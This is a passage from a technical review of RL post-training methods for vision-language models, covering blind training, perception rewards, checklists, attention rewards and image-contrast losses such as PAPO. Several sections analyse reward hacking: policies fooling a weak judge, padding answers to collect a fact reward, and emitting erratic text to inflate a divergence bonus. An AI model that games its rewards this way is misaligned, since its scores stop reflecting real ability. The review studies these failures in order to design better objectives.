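The 7B model depended even less on the training images. Normal training raised its accuracy from 23.5% to 48.3%. Training on grey canvases raised it to 42.8%, achieving 78% of that gain. The 78% estimate is based on one run of each kind and has a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 92%.

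On the 497 problems where the scoring program could find an answer in the untrained 3B model's response, the two blind conditions produced just over half of the normal gain. Blind training therefore seems to do more than teach the model to state its answer clearly, which would raise the score on the other 104 problems without improving the model's geometry.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, ran similar experiments with GRPO on Geometry3K and tested the resulting models on four other maths benchmarks. They also tried pairing each question with the wrong diagram, and keeping the right diagram but deleting the question.

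| Training | 3B average | 7B average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.72 | 50.89 |
| Normal | 44.74 | 53.52 |
| Blank images | 42.25 | 53.15 |
| Images from other questions | 42.45 | 54.23 |
| Question text removed | 42.34 | 53.51 |

Training with blank images gave the 3B model 50% of the normal gain and the 7B model 86%, close to what Ye and colleagues measured. The 7B model did best when trained with the wrong diagrams, but its 0.7-point lead is too small to show that wrong diagrams help. The pattern also held for CLEVR, a set of questions about pictures of simple solid shapes. The 7B model averaged 51.93 after training on CLEVR with the pictures and 52.37 after training with blank ones.

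Larger models can also gain from text alone. *Magistral* (2025) reports that after Mistral AI trained its Mistral Small 3 and Medium 3 models on text-only problems, scores rose by 5 points to 70% on MMMU and by 12 points to 52.1% on the vision version of the harder MMMU-Pro. In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026), text-only SFT and GRPO raised the score of a 7B model that also takes audio from 3.6 to 13.1 on a test of tool use, while training on all the input types gave 13.3.

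Text training doesn't always transfer to images, though. *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that models nearly mastered tasks such as computing a shape's area when the shape was described in words. When the shape appeared in an image, the 7B version answered only 28.0% correctly.

### Why the image can matter only at the test

Training without images depends on the model sometimes guessing the right answer. Before training, Zhang and colleagues' 7B model solved 9.7% of Geometry3K problems when given a blank image. If every problem were equally easy to guess, 40% of groups of five answers would contain both right and wrong ones. The true share is lower because some problems are easier to guess than others, but it is enough to train on. Some correct guesses also contain sound reasoning, such as the right theorem applied to assumed numbers,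 and GRPO reinforces that reasoning along with the guess.

A model can need the image at test time even if the training that improved it used no images. Suppose a model reads a diagram correctly 60% of the time and, when it does, solves the problem 30% of the time, so its accuracy is 18%. Training on geometry without images raises the second figure to 50% and leaves the first unchanged, so accuracy with diagrams rises to 30%. If the diagram is removed at test time, the model has nothing to read, and its better geometry hardly helps.

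The measurements fit this account. In Ye and colleagues' table, no kind of training raised the score by as much as five points when the test had no diagrams. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, replacing the images with blanks cut the average score of the 7B model trained with images from 53.5 to 30.7, and that of the model trained without them from 53.2 to 31.5.

One set of results seems to contradict this. In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the 7B Qwen2.5-VL on ViRL39K, a public collection of image questions, and describe removing the images only at test time. The model trained with GRPO averaged 62.0% on six benchmarks with images and 58.3% with text alone. The model trained with DAPO rose from 55.8% to 56.3% when the images were removed. Gao and colleagues conclude that such models have become "blind reasoners" and propose a training objective to prevent this,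 which the next section covers.

Gao and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with the other tests. On MathVista, blank images lowered their GRPO model's accuracy only from 65.5% to 64.8%, while Zhang and colleagues' GRPO model fell from 70.0% to 33.4%. Training data probably doesn't explain the difference, because Ye and colleagues also trained a 7B model on ViRL39K and found it at least 20 points more accurate on held-out questions with images than without them. Gao and colleagues' results look much more like those of models trained without images and then tested with them. Whatever the reason, their results are weak evidence that trained models ignore images.

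### Deleting the text as well

If blind training works through the question text, deleting that text should remove the gains. *SeePhys Pro* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with black images and GSPO, a relative of GRPO that applies clipping to whole answers. The training questions covered physics and maths, and GPT-5-mini had judged that they needed the image. With a quarter of the text deleted, blind training raised the 4B Qwen3-VL's accuracy on MathVerse by up to 26.6 points. With all the text deleted, it added almost nothing. On MMK12, a school-level test, the gain fell from 19.0 points to less than one. These figures come from the best checkpoint, which overstates the gain in every run, but that can't explain such a large decline.

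No single part of the text accounted for the gains. Deleting the answer options reduced them most visibly in maths, while in physics they usually persisted when any one part, such as the numbers or the formulas, was deleted. A question that can't be solved without its diagram can still be useful for training, because thousands of such questions share templates, typical answers and solution methods.

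Xiang and colleagues also built a benchmark of 1,000 physics problems, each in four versions, to check whether training improves a model's use of diagrams. The first version is all text. The second moves the structure of the system, such as how the parts of a circuit connect, into a diagram. The third also moves the labels and quantities into the diagram, and the fourth puts the entire problem, including the handwritten question, into one image. A model that reads images as accurately as it reads text should score the same on all four.

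Across 15 models, average accuracy fell from 49.2% on the first version to 46.1%, 38.7% and 35.8% on the second, third and fourth. It fell most when the quantities moved into the diagram and the model had to work out which label belonged to which object. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 74.0% to 46.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best on the fourth version, fell only from 71.0% to 66.5%. A group of 100 high-school students scored 54.0% on the text and 56.0% on the images.

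Training the 4B model on physics questions raised its accuracy on every version, but it didn't close the gap.

| Training | All text | All image | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 6.4% | 3.5 |
| Normal | 18.3% | 10.8% | 7.5 |
| Blind | 20.9% | 13.0% | 7.9 |

The wider gap partly reflects higher scores overall. As a share of its accuracy on text, the model's accuracy on images fell from 65% to 59% with normal training and to 62% with blind training, so by this measure it became slightly worse at applying its physics knowledge when a problem was presented as an image. Training with the real images gave no advantage here, though it helped the same model more clearly on two other physics benchmarks.

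### Which visual skills improve

A maths score depends on both reading the diagram and solving the problem, so Ye and colleagues tested visual skills separately, using plots of labelled points. In the easiest task, an arrow marks a point and the model reads its coordinate. In a harder one, the question names the point and the model has to locate it first. Each question is asked about two images that differ in one fact, which changes the answer. The model must get both right, so a model that ignores the image scores zero because it gives the same answer twice.

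Geometry3K training mostly improved the easier skill. The 3B model's accuracy on marked points started at 32.0% and rose by 14.3 percentage points with real diagrams and 13.8 with grey canvases. Its accuracy on named points started at 45.5%, then rose by 1.8 percentage points with real diagrams and fell by 2.8 with grey canvases. The 7B model did learn something from the diagrams, since its accuracy on named points rose by 3.5 percentage points with them and by 1.2 with grey canvases.

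Other recent work also finds little improvement in perception. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) separately tests vision, reasoning and the connection between them, and concludes that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens reasoning and its connection to vision. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) estimates how much accuracy a model could still gain from better perception, and finds that GRPO reduced this potential gain on only two benchmarks.

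### Losing points during long training

A model can lose visual skills even when it trains on real images. In two runs of 400 steps each, Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model on Geometry3K with real diagrams, this time also updating the vision encoder.

| Steps | Geometry3K, run 1 | Geometry3K, run 2 | Named points, run 1 | Named points, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
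| 100 | 43.1% | 42.8% | 47.7% | 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3% | 49.6% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| 300 | 46.4% | 44.9% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| 400 | 43.6% | 45.3% | 40.7% | 41.3% |

By the end of training, the model solved far more geometry problems than before but was worse at locating a named point. Ye and colleagues call this loss "grounding corrosion". A developer who watched only the Geometry3K score would have missed both this loss and the changes in which problems the model could solve. Between steps 100 and 400 of the first run, 137 of the 601 problems switched between right and wrong, for a net gain of three.

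The geometry score peaked at step 200, when the drop in the score on named points was still within the margin of error. Both scores fell after that, so some of the drop may be ordinary overtraining, and stopping earlier would have avoided most of it. These runs also used a different encoder, selection of problems and reward from the 100-step runs, so the experiment doesn't show which change caused the drop.

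The three shorter blind runs, trained on grey canvases, each failed on 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, mostly the same ones. All three were wrong on 40 images and gave the same wrong answer on 39 of them. The most common mistake was answering 1 where the correct coordinate was −1. Geometry problems usually ask for lengths and angles, which are positive, so training may have taught the model to drop minus signs. At least one run with real diagrams gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 39 images, so blank images can't be the whole cause.

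### Questions that require looking

These results suggest changing the training questions instead of the algorithm. Ye and colleagues propose using questions whose correct answers depend on the image and that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so that GRPO has differences in reward to learn from.

In one scene, eight labelled points lie on a grid. The question is "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The model has to find the lowest point, K8 at (−1, −1), and answer −1. In the altered twin, only K8 has moved, to (6, −1). It is still the lowest point, but the answer is now 6. Since the wording doesn't change, a policy that always answers −1 gets one twin right and the other wrong.

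The second question is which labelled point is lowest, and the answer is K8 for both twins. In other pairs, the alteration changes which point is lowest or leaves the answer the same, so the model can't succeed by treating every alteration as relevant. The training set has 720 scenes of 8 or 12 points. Each scene has two twins with two questions per twin, which makes 2,880 prompts.

Before training, the 7B model tried each prompt 16 times with the image and 16 times without it. Without the image, it was right in 133 of 46,080 attempts, or 0.3%. On 93% of the prompts, the image helped and the model's 16 attempts with it included both right and wrong answers.

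Training used ordinary GRPO with the vision encoder frozen. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for format. The test used new scenes with 20 points, more than in any training scene.

| Task on 20-point scenes | Untrained | Grey canvases, 30 steps | Real images, 30 steps | Real images, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the target and read its coordinate | 42.5% | 38.5% | 74.0% | 87.5% |
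| Read a named point | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Read a point marked by an arrow | 61.0% | 64.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| Name the target | 82.5% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

The second and third tasks never appeared in training. On the first task, the model trained on real images beat the model trained without them by an average of 35 points over four pairs of runs. When the trained models were given a grey canvas at test time, they got all of these questions wrong.

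Training reward would have been a poor measure of progress, because it passed 97% of the maximum by step 13, while accuracy on crowded scenes kept rising until step 75.

### Ruling out practice with the text

The grey-canvas run shows that the gain depends on the images, but it is a weaker control than it first appears because the blind model had hardly any reward to learn from. Almost every group of answers was entirely wrong at the first step, and even at step 30 no blind run answered more than about 5% of its training questions correctly. On Geometry3K, by contrast, blind guesses were right often enough to learn from.

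To address this problem, Ye and colleagues ran another control in which they kept the images and added a written caption to each training prompt. A 72B model wrote the captions without seeing the questions. The untrained 7B model could answer 58% of the questions about 8-point scenes and 44.5% of those about 12-point scenes from the captions alone. The model trained with captions earned nearly all the available reward during training, as did the one trained without them. But when tested on images alone, it had gained only 12.0 points on finding and reading the target, compared with 32.3 for the model trained without captions. The model learned much less from the images when it could get the answer by reading the caption.

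The exact form of the question matters less. In three further runs, the model practised two tasks separately: giving the coordinate of a named point, and naming the lowest or otherwise specified point. It never practised the combined task, yet it reached 70% to 72%, about four percentage points below the original version. With three runs of each kind, that difference could be due to chance.

### The cost, and mixing in ordinary questions

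Training only on coordinate plots damaged other abilities. Ye and colleagues therefore mixed the new questions with ordinary ones from ViRL39K, keeping the amount of training the same. The first column below shows results on a separate development set of 20-point scenes. Blank cells mark unreported tests.

| Share of coordinate questions | Find and read the target | ViRL39K | MathVista | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
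| Untrained | 47.0% | 50.9% | 68.2% | 53.6% |
| None | 46.0% | 54.8% | | |
| One third | 74.5% | 51.9% | 69.6% | 54.7% |
| All | 80.0% | 41.9% | 53.2% | 45.7% |

When one third of the training questions were about coordinates, the model got over 80% of the full improvement at finding targets and kept its general accuracy, though it scored about three points lower on ViRL39K than when trained on ordinary questions alone. When all the questions were about coordinates, most of the drop on ViRL39K was in multiple-choice questions, a format absent from the new data. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

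The skill transferred well to a separately built test of named points, where accuracy rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. It transferred much less to other formats. Accuracy at reading marked values in a different style of plot rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, and accuracy at reading tables hardly changed, though it was already almost perfect. Training on a second set of constructed questions raised accuracy on marked points by 15 to 23 percentage points but didn't help the model locate named points, so training on questions that need the image doesn't necessarily improve every skill the image could be used to teach.

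All the trained models in this experiment are from the Qwen2.5-VL family and have 3 or 7 billion parameters. Coordinate scenes are also unusually easy to control, because a program can move one point and compute exactly how the answer changes. A similar edit to a street photograph may also change shadows, overlaps and other clues. To repeat the experiment with photographs, researchers would first have to measure how much each question depends on its image.

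Existing benchmarks vary widely on that measure. Ye and colleagues compute how much of a model's accuracy above chance remains without the image:

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\mathrm{blind}} - c}{a_{\mathrm{image}} - c},$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is the score from random guessing. On MathVerse's multiple-choice questions, the untrained 3B model scored 46.5% with images, 39.4% without them, and would score 26.0% by chance, so about two thirds of its advantage over chance survived. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, only about a quarter survived, and on MMStar none did.

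### New abilities or existing ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Ye and colleagues leave the question open. They cite evidence that models without this training can match trained ones when allowed many attempts, and that some Qwen models get better at maths even when trained with random rewards.

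Their own results could mean that GRPO taught the model a new skill or that it made an unreliable one dependable. On 35 of the 20-point questions, the untrained model couldn't name the target, and training raised its accuracy at finding and reading those targets from 14% to 63%, which looks like a new skill. But before training, the model had answered most of the training questions correctly at least once in 16 attempts, so it may have had the skill but used it unreliably.

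Because the vision encoder was frozen, the improvement must come from how the language model uses the visual tokens. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) reports something similar for models trained on FrozenLake, a game of crossing an icy grid. After training, simple classifiers recovered about as much information from the vision encoder as before, but more from the later layers of the language model. Increasing the untrained model's attention to the image reproduced part of the benefit.

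If a fixed change in attention can produce some of the gain, the untrained model already had the ability needed for at least that part. Ye and colleagues scored only one answer to each 20-point question, generated by always taking the most likely next token, so their test can't show whether the rest of the gain came from a skill the model lacked or one it seldom used. It would help to sample a hundred answers per question from the untrained model and count how often it finds the target.

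## Rewards and losses that tie answers to the image

Ye and colleagues changed the training questions so that GRPO would improve perception. Other researchers have kept ordinary questions and changed the training signal. Some add a reward for reading the image correctly, while others add a loss term that favours answers whose probability depends on the image.

Both groups start from the errors that remain after GRPO training. Wang and colleagues trained the 3B Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on ViRL39K and sorted 200 of its wrong answers by hand. Misread images caused 67% of them, for example when the model attached the label $x$ to the wrong side of a triangle. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) did a smaller count for a 7B model and attributed 78% of 50 wrong answers on MathVista and 76% of 25 on MathVerse to perception errors. Their project, *Perception-R1*, is unrelated to Yu and colleagues' detection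 work of the same name.

The share of perception errors also rises when training removes the other kinds, so these percentages don't prove that GRPO fails to improve perception. A more useful comparison comes from Xiao and colleagues, who had annotators read the 7B model's solutions to the same 50 geometry problems before and after GRPO. Correct answers rose from 30 to 38, but solutions that described the diagram correctly rose only from 22 to 24. After training, 15 of the 38 correct answers came from solutions that misread the diagram.

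### Checking the reasoning against visual facts

Perception-R1 pays the model for stating true facts about the image on the way to its answer. To collect the facts, Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the 2,101 training problems of Geometry3K and kept the 1,442 it got right. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-32B, then extracted short visual facts from each solution, such as "GE = 10". During GRPO, the same text-only model reads each of the policy's answers and decides, fact by fact, whether the answer reflects it. If $o_j$ is 1 when fact $j$ appears and 0 otherwise, and there are $m$ facts, then

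$$r_{\mathrm{vis}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} o_j, \qquad r = 0.1\,r_{\mathrm{fmt}} + 0.9\,r_{\mathrm{acc}} + 0.7\,r_{\mathrm{vis}} + r_{\mathrm{rep}},$$

where $r_{\mathrm{rep}}$ is a penalty for repeated phrases.

For a problem with four facts, a well-formatted correct answer scores 1.7 if it mentions all four and 1.175 if it mentions only one. Ordinary GRPO would give both answers the same reward. A well-formatted wrong answer that mentions all four facts scores 0.8. The weights make a correct answer score higher than a wrong one, as long as neither loses much for repetition.

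The 7B Qwen2.5-VL averaged 50.6 on eight benchmarks after ordinary GRPO and 53.0 with the full reward. The visual reward accounts for only part of this gain. Adding it without the repetition penalty raised the average to 51.6, while adding the penalty without the visual reward raised it to 51.7. The method also beat GRPO by 2.1 points when both were trained on a different set of 16,800 questions with no geometry.

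Changing the weight from 0.7 to 0.1 or 0.9 moved the average score by only about half a point. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's normalisation, which magnifies small differences in reward, as it did with VAPO's perception reward.

The reward counts the listed facts that appear and ignores everything else. A policy that writes "GE = 10" along with several false statements is not penalized for the false ones unless they lead it to a wrong answer. Writing more is therefore an easy way to raise the reward, and Xiao and colleagues added the repetition penalty because answers became repetitive without it.

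The policy can also exploit the judge. With a 7B judge in place of the 32B one, the visual reward rose quickly and levelled off early, while accuracy on MathVerse fell to 46.1%, below the untrained model's 47.4%. Using a VLM judge that could see the image didn't help either. Its scores levelled off after about 100 steps, and the trained model averaged 51.0. Random mistakes did less harm: when Xiao and colleagues flipped 20% of the 32B judge's verdicts at random, the average was 51.5, still above ordinary GRPO. A plausible reason is that a weak judge tends to be fooled by the same kinds of text, which the policy can learn to produce, but it can't learn to trigger random errors.

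### PEARL's checklist

A judge is needed only because free-form reasoning is hard to score by rule. In *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) avoid using one by asking about the image separately. Their method, PEARL, gives each training problem a checklist of a few simple questions with short answers that a fixed rule can mark, such as a count or a label. GPT-4.1 writes the checklist from the problem and its answer.

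At each step the policy answers the whole checklist five times, without reasoning. Let $\bar R_p$ be the share of correct answers over all five attempts. If it is exactly zero, PEARL skips the main problem. Otherwise the policy also solves the main problem five times, and PEARL scales the resulting advantages:

$$\hat A_r \leftarrow \hat A_r \cdot \min(\bar R_p,\, 0.5), \qquad \mathcal J = \mathcal J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\hat A_r) + 0.1\,\mathcal J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\hat A_p).$$

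The second term trains the policy on the checklist itself, with advantages $\hat A_p$ computed from the checklist scores.

With four questions and five attempts at each, the policy gives 20 short answers. One correct answer is enough to open the gate, so the checklist is very easy to pass. The multiplier filters more. It cuts the reasoning advantages to a twentieth if one answer is correct and to half if ten are. More than ten correct answers make no further difference.

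The check also applies to the problem as a whole, so all five solutions get the same multiplier. If one of them misreads the diagram but reaches the right answer by luck, PEARL reinforces it as strongly as a correct solution based on an accurate reading. Perception-R1's reward can distinguish these cases.

Zhang and colleagues added the parts to GRPO one at a time, training the 7B Qwen2.5-VL on ViRL39K and testing it on six reasoning benchmarks.

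| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 40.1 |
| GRPO | 44.2 |
| with checklist reward | 45.8 |
| and a looser filter for uniform groups, no KL penalty | 46.7 |
| and the gate and multiplier | 47.9 |

The looser filter keeps a problem if either the checklist scores or the solution scores vary, so a problem the model always solves can still train its perception. (The paper's abstract gives the gain over GRPO on MathVerse as 6.6 points, but its results table shows 4.4.)

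Practice on the checklist seems to be the essential part. With its weight set to zero, the average was only 44.8. In another experiment, training the 7B model only on checklist questions for Geometry3K raised its average to 42.4, compared with 43.0 for training on the geometry problems and 45.4 for PEARL. These short factual questions, answered without reasoning, improved mathematical reasoning almost as much as the problems did. But a longer checklist based on a full description of each image gave 45.5 on ViRL39K instead of 47.9, perhaps because questions about details that don't matter to the problem dilute the signal.

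PEARL also improved Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model that ordinary GRPO made worse. The model's average score was 62.0 before training, 61.1 after GRPO and 63.5 after PEARL. Training used settings chosen for the older model, including a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer.

The policy may be able to answer some checklist questions without the image, although there is no judge for it to persuade. GPT-4.1 can base a question on a fact in the problem's text or work backwards to one from the final answer. The policy could earn those points by reading the text or by learning which answers are typical, as in blind training. Running the checklists without images would show how large this problem is.

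### Paying for attention

Luo and colleagues, whose visual attention score appeared earlier, turned a version of that score into a reward. Their method is called attention-guided visual anchoring and reflection (AVAR). For a correct answer, it computes how much attention each generated token gives to the image, divided by the attention it gives to the system prompt, and averages this ratio over all tokens $t$ and layers $l$:

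$$r_{\mathrm{att}} = \frac{1}{|T|\,|L|}\sum_{t,\,l}\frac{A^{l}_{t,\mathrm{image}}}{A^{l}_{t,\mathrm{system}}}, \qquad r = r_{\mathrm{acc}} + 0.3\,r_{\mathrm{att}} + 0.1\,r_{\mathrm{fmt}}.$$

Wrong answers get an $r_{\mathrm{att}}$ of zero. The method needs no annotations and no judge, only the model's own attention weights.

Under the formula as printed, the attention reward can be larger than the reward for a correct answer. Measured on the user's tokens, the attention score is 7.5 for the untrained 7B Qwen2.5-VL and 18.9 for the fully trained model. If generated tokens have similar ratios, the trained model's attention reward would be about 5.7, compared with 1 for a correct answer. Suppose two of five answers are correct, with ratios of 14 and 18, and all five are well formatted. The correct answers get rewards of 5.3 and 6.5, and the three wrong ones get 0.1 each. The advantages are +1.00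 and +1.42 for the correct answers and −0.81 for each wrong one, so correctness still matters most in a mixed group. If all five answers are correct, the update depends only on differences in attention.

A policy can raise this ratio simply by attending less to the system prompt. GRPO also reinforces whatever text appears in high-scoring answers, which may include phrases such as "check the image again" that increase attention to the image for a few tokens without changing what follows. AVAR's SFT data contains many such phrases because AVAR uses a language model to insert them into the worked solutions.

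AVAR's results look strong, but they come from three changes made in sequence.

| Training | Average of seven benchmarks | Attention score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 7.5 |
| SFT on solutions that refer back to the image | 51.0 | 10.1 |
| with a loss that raises attention to the image | 52.6 | 13.8 |
| and GRPO with the attention reward | 56.1 | 18.9 |

The last step introduces reinforcement learning and the attention reward together. Luo and colleagues don't compare this step with GRPO on the same 17,900 questions without the reward, so the reward could account for all, some or none of the 3.5-point gain. The same sequence raised Llama-3.2-Vision-11B from 37.2 to 46.7, with 2.7 points of that gain coming from the last step.

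### PAPO: asking the answer to depend on the image

Wang and colleagues change the loss instead. Their method, perception-aware policy optimisation (PAPO), leaves GRPO's rewards alone and compares two sets of probabilities for the same answer. The policy writes an answer $o$ with the image in view. A program then blacks out a random 60% of the image's patches to make $I_{\mathrm{mask}}$, and the policy computes how probable the same answer would have been with the damaged image. PAPO adds a bonus for the difference:

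$$\mathcal J_{\mathrm{PAPO}} = \mathcal J_{\mathrm{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(o \mid I,q)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(o \mid I_{\mathrm{mask}},q)\big) - \eta\,\mathcal H[\pi_\theta] - \eta\,\mathcal H[\pi_\theta^{\mathrm{mask}}].$$

The idea resembles mDPO's image contrast, but PAPO needs no preference pairs. The entropies $\mathcal H$ measure how spread out the policy's predictions are with the true image and with the masked one.

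PAPO's bonus applies to every answer, right or wrong. If the policy misreads a blurred label as 7 and builds its solution on that, the 7 depends on the image just as a correct reading would, so the bonus encourages that dependence too. PAPO relies on the ordinary answer reward to steer the policy towards correct readings.

Wang and colleagues estimate the divergence as $v - \log v - 1$, where $v$ is the answer's probability with the image divided by its probability with the mask. This is the same expression as in GRPO's KL penalty, except that the printed formula has the ratio the other way up, and that makes a large difference to extreme values. Applied to single tokens, it gives:

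| Token is more likely with the image by a factor of | PAPO's printed estimate | GRPO's form |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 94 | 3.6 |

With $\gamma = 0.02$, a token in the last row adds 1.9 to the objective, more than the advantage of a correct answer in the car park example. If the code follows the printed formula, a few extreme tokens can dominate the update.

Neither form has an upper limit, so training can collapse. The 3B model's average rose steadily as $\gamma$ went from 0.005 to 0.02, then dropped to 34.4 at 0.04, far below the 47.9 of ordinary GRPO. The 7B model had already collapsed at 0.02. Its answers began sensibly and then filled with irrelevant words and numbers, and the divergence varied 8.4 times as much from token to token as in a model that did not collapse. The policy had apparently learned to produce erratic text because such text easily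 makes the two sets of probabilities differ.

Both entropies rose as this happened, which is why PAPO subtracts them. With $\eta = 0.05$, the 7B run stayed stable and averaged 61.7. A stronger KL penalty towards the reference model also prevented collapse but averaged 60.4. The weight must be chosen carefully, because a run with $\eta = 0.01$ still collapsed late in training.

Blacking out the whole image led to faster collapse and smaller gains than masking part of it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a black image teaches the model to attend to the image regardless of its content, while a partly masked image still shows a scene, with only some of the detail missing. Masking the most prominent patches, chosen with a separate vision encoder, also worked less well than masking patches at random.

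### What PAPO's results support

PAPO's abstract reports relative gains of 4.4% to 17.5%. These depend heavily on which run PAPO is compared with. The table gives average accuracy over nine test sets, one of which is a subset of another.

| Starting method | 3B without PAPO | 3B with PAPO | 7B without PAPO | 7B with PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.92 | 49.92 | 58.78 | 61.66 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 50.18 | 53.15 | 61.30 | 61.47 |
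| DAPO | 52.40 | 55.24 | 55.01 | 63.16 |
| DAPO with an entropy term | | | 62.27 | 63.16 |

The 17.5% figure comes from the 7B comparison with DAPO, whose run had collapsed and finished below ordinary GRPO. With its own entropy term, DAPO reached 62.27, which reduces PAPO's lead from 8.2 points to 0.9. Even with that term, DAPO eventually became unstable, so avoiding collapse is an advantage of PAPO, but it isn't evidence of better perception.

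The 7B model scored 2.9 points higher on average across nine test sets than the same model trained with ordinary GRPO. About three fifths of this gain comes from one test, counting objects in computer-generated scenes, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The average gain on the other eight was 1.3 points, and accuracy on We-Math fell by 1.3 points.

Counting requires the image, so this improvement could be what the method is supposed to produce. But the run that collapsed with $\eta = 0.01$ scored even higher on counting, at 92.5%, while doing worse than ordinary GRPO on MathVista and MathVerse. Dropping GRPO's KL penalty without adding PAPO raises the 7B average to 61.30, which is almost the whole gain, and adding PAPO to that version contributes another 0.2 points.

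The 3B results are more convincing. PAPO added between 2.0 and 3.0 points in all three comparisons, and a smaller share of the gain came from counting. A 2B version of Qwen3-VL also scored 2.5 points higher with PAPO than with GRPO. In Zhang and colleagues' tests for PEARL, PAPO improved on GRPO by 1.2 points at 3B and 1.6 at 7B. Combined with DAPO, it gained 2.6 points at 3B and lost 0.7 at 7B. PAPO seems to help small models fairly reliably, while its effect on larger ones seems to depend on how well the baseline was tuned.

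### Weighting single tokens

PAPO applies its bonus to every token, although most words in a solution have little to do with the picture. The same comparison of probabilities can identify the words that depend on it. For example, after writing "The number of red cars is", the policy might give "three" a probability of 0.8 with the image and 0.2 with most of it masked. If all other words share the remaining probability in the same proportions in both cases, the divergence at this position is 0.83. For "of" after "number", the probabilities might be 0.98 and 0.97, and the divergence is 0.002. Researchers call this divergence a token's visual dependency, or token perception.

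Visually-perceptive policy optimisation (VPPO) weights each answer's advantage by the answer's overall visual dependency, then updates the policy only on the tokens that depend most on the image. In a geometry solution, these would mainly be the lengths and labels read from the diagram, so most of the algebra would get no direct update. VPPO avoids one of PAPO's problems because below-average answers have negative advantages, which stay negative after the weighting. A misread label in a wrong answer therefore becomes less likely, even if it depended strongly on the image.

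A token can depend heavily on the image even when the model can't interpret the image clearly, so Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation*, add the policy's uncertainty to the measure. They had the 7B Qwen2.5-VL answer 100 questions 128 times each. In correct answers, the more a token depended on the image, the more certain the model was about it. In wrong answers, the model stayed uncertain even about tokens that depended heavily on the image, perhaps because it couldn't make out the relevant detail.

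Their method, TPAE, uses this pattern to find suspicious tokens during GRPO. For each distinct token, such as "angle", it collects the visual dependency and uncertainty at every place the token occurs in the correct answers to the same question, and fits a two-dimensional bell curve to them. It then measures how far each occurrence in any answer lies from the centre of the curve. This distance $M$ is in standard deviations and allows for the correlation between the two quantities. Tokens beyond 3.03, which should exclude only 1% of normal cases, lose part of their advantage:

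$$\hat A^{\mathrm{TPAE}} = \hat A + \sigma\big(\min(0,\; 3.03 - M)\big) - 0.5.$$

The penalty is 0.22 for a token at a distance of 4, 0.45 for one at 6, and never more than 0.5. A very unusual token in a correct answer with an advantage of +1.22 is still reinforced, but less strongly. Tokens that never occur in a correct answer get no penalty, so this term does not discourage a wholly new mistake, though the answer reward still applies.

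In the wrong answers from the first experiment, 7.6% of tokens were more than three standard deviations from the mean. Annotators examined 200 of these tokens and linked 68.5% to perception errors and 18.8% to reasoning errors. A control would make these figures more informative, because every token came from a wrong answer and annotators might often have linked ordinary tokens nearby to the same errors. The detector also raises false alarms. In one of the paper's examples, it flags the formatting around the final answer.

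| Average of seven benchmarks | Without TPAE | With TPAE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 43.9 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 45.0 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO | 58.3 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, DAPO | 58.9 | 61.4 |

The gains are consistent across two models and two algorithms, while PAPO's gains at this size are less consistent. Zhang and Liao also list VPPO at 47.6 and the DAPO version of PAPO at 46.4. The PAPO comparison is less certain than it looks, because four of PAPO's seven scores match those reported by Wang and colleagues to two decimal places and may have been copied from their paper.

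### Stable under noise, different under masking

PAPO's bonus can't separate a policy that reads the image from one that reacts to any change in it. Gao and colleagues' differential objective addresses this with a third version of each image, which has mild noise but shows the same content. In outline, it adds two terms to the usual objective:

$$+\;\gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I_{\mathrm{mask}})\big)\;-\;\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I_{\mathrm{noise}})\big).$$

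The policy should change its predictions when the content disappears and keep them when only the surface of the image changes.

Consider two policies that both give "three" a probability of 0.9 with the true image and 0.3 with the masked one. With the noisy image, the erratic policy drops to 0.3 and the steady one stays at 0.88. If all other answers are treated as a single alternative, the masking term is 0.79 for both, so PAPO would reward them equally. The noise term is 0.79 for the erratic policy and 0.002 for the steady one. With equal weights, subtracting the noise term cancels the erratic policy's bonus and leaves the steady policy with nearly all of its bonus. This should also reduce the incentive for PAPO's kind of collapse, because the noise term penalizes text that varies with every disturbance.

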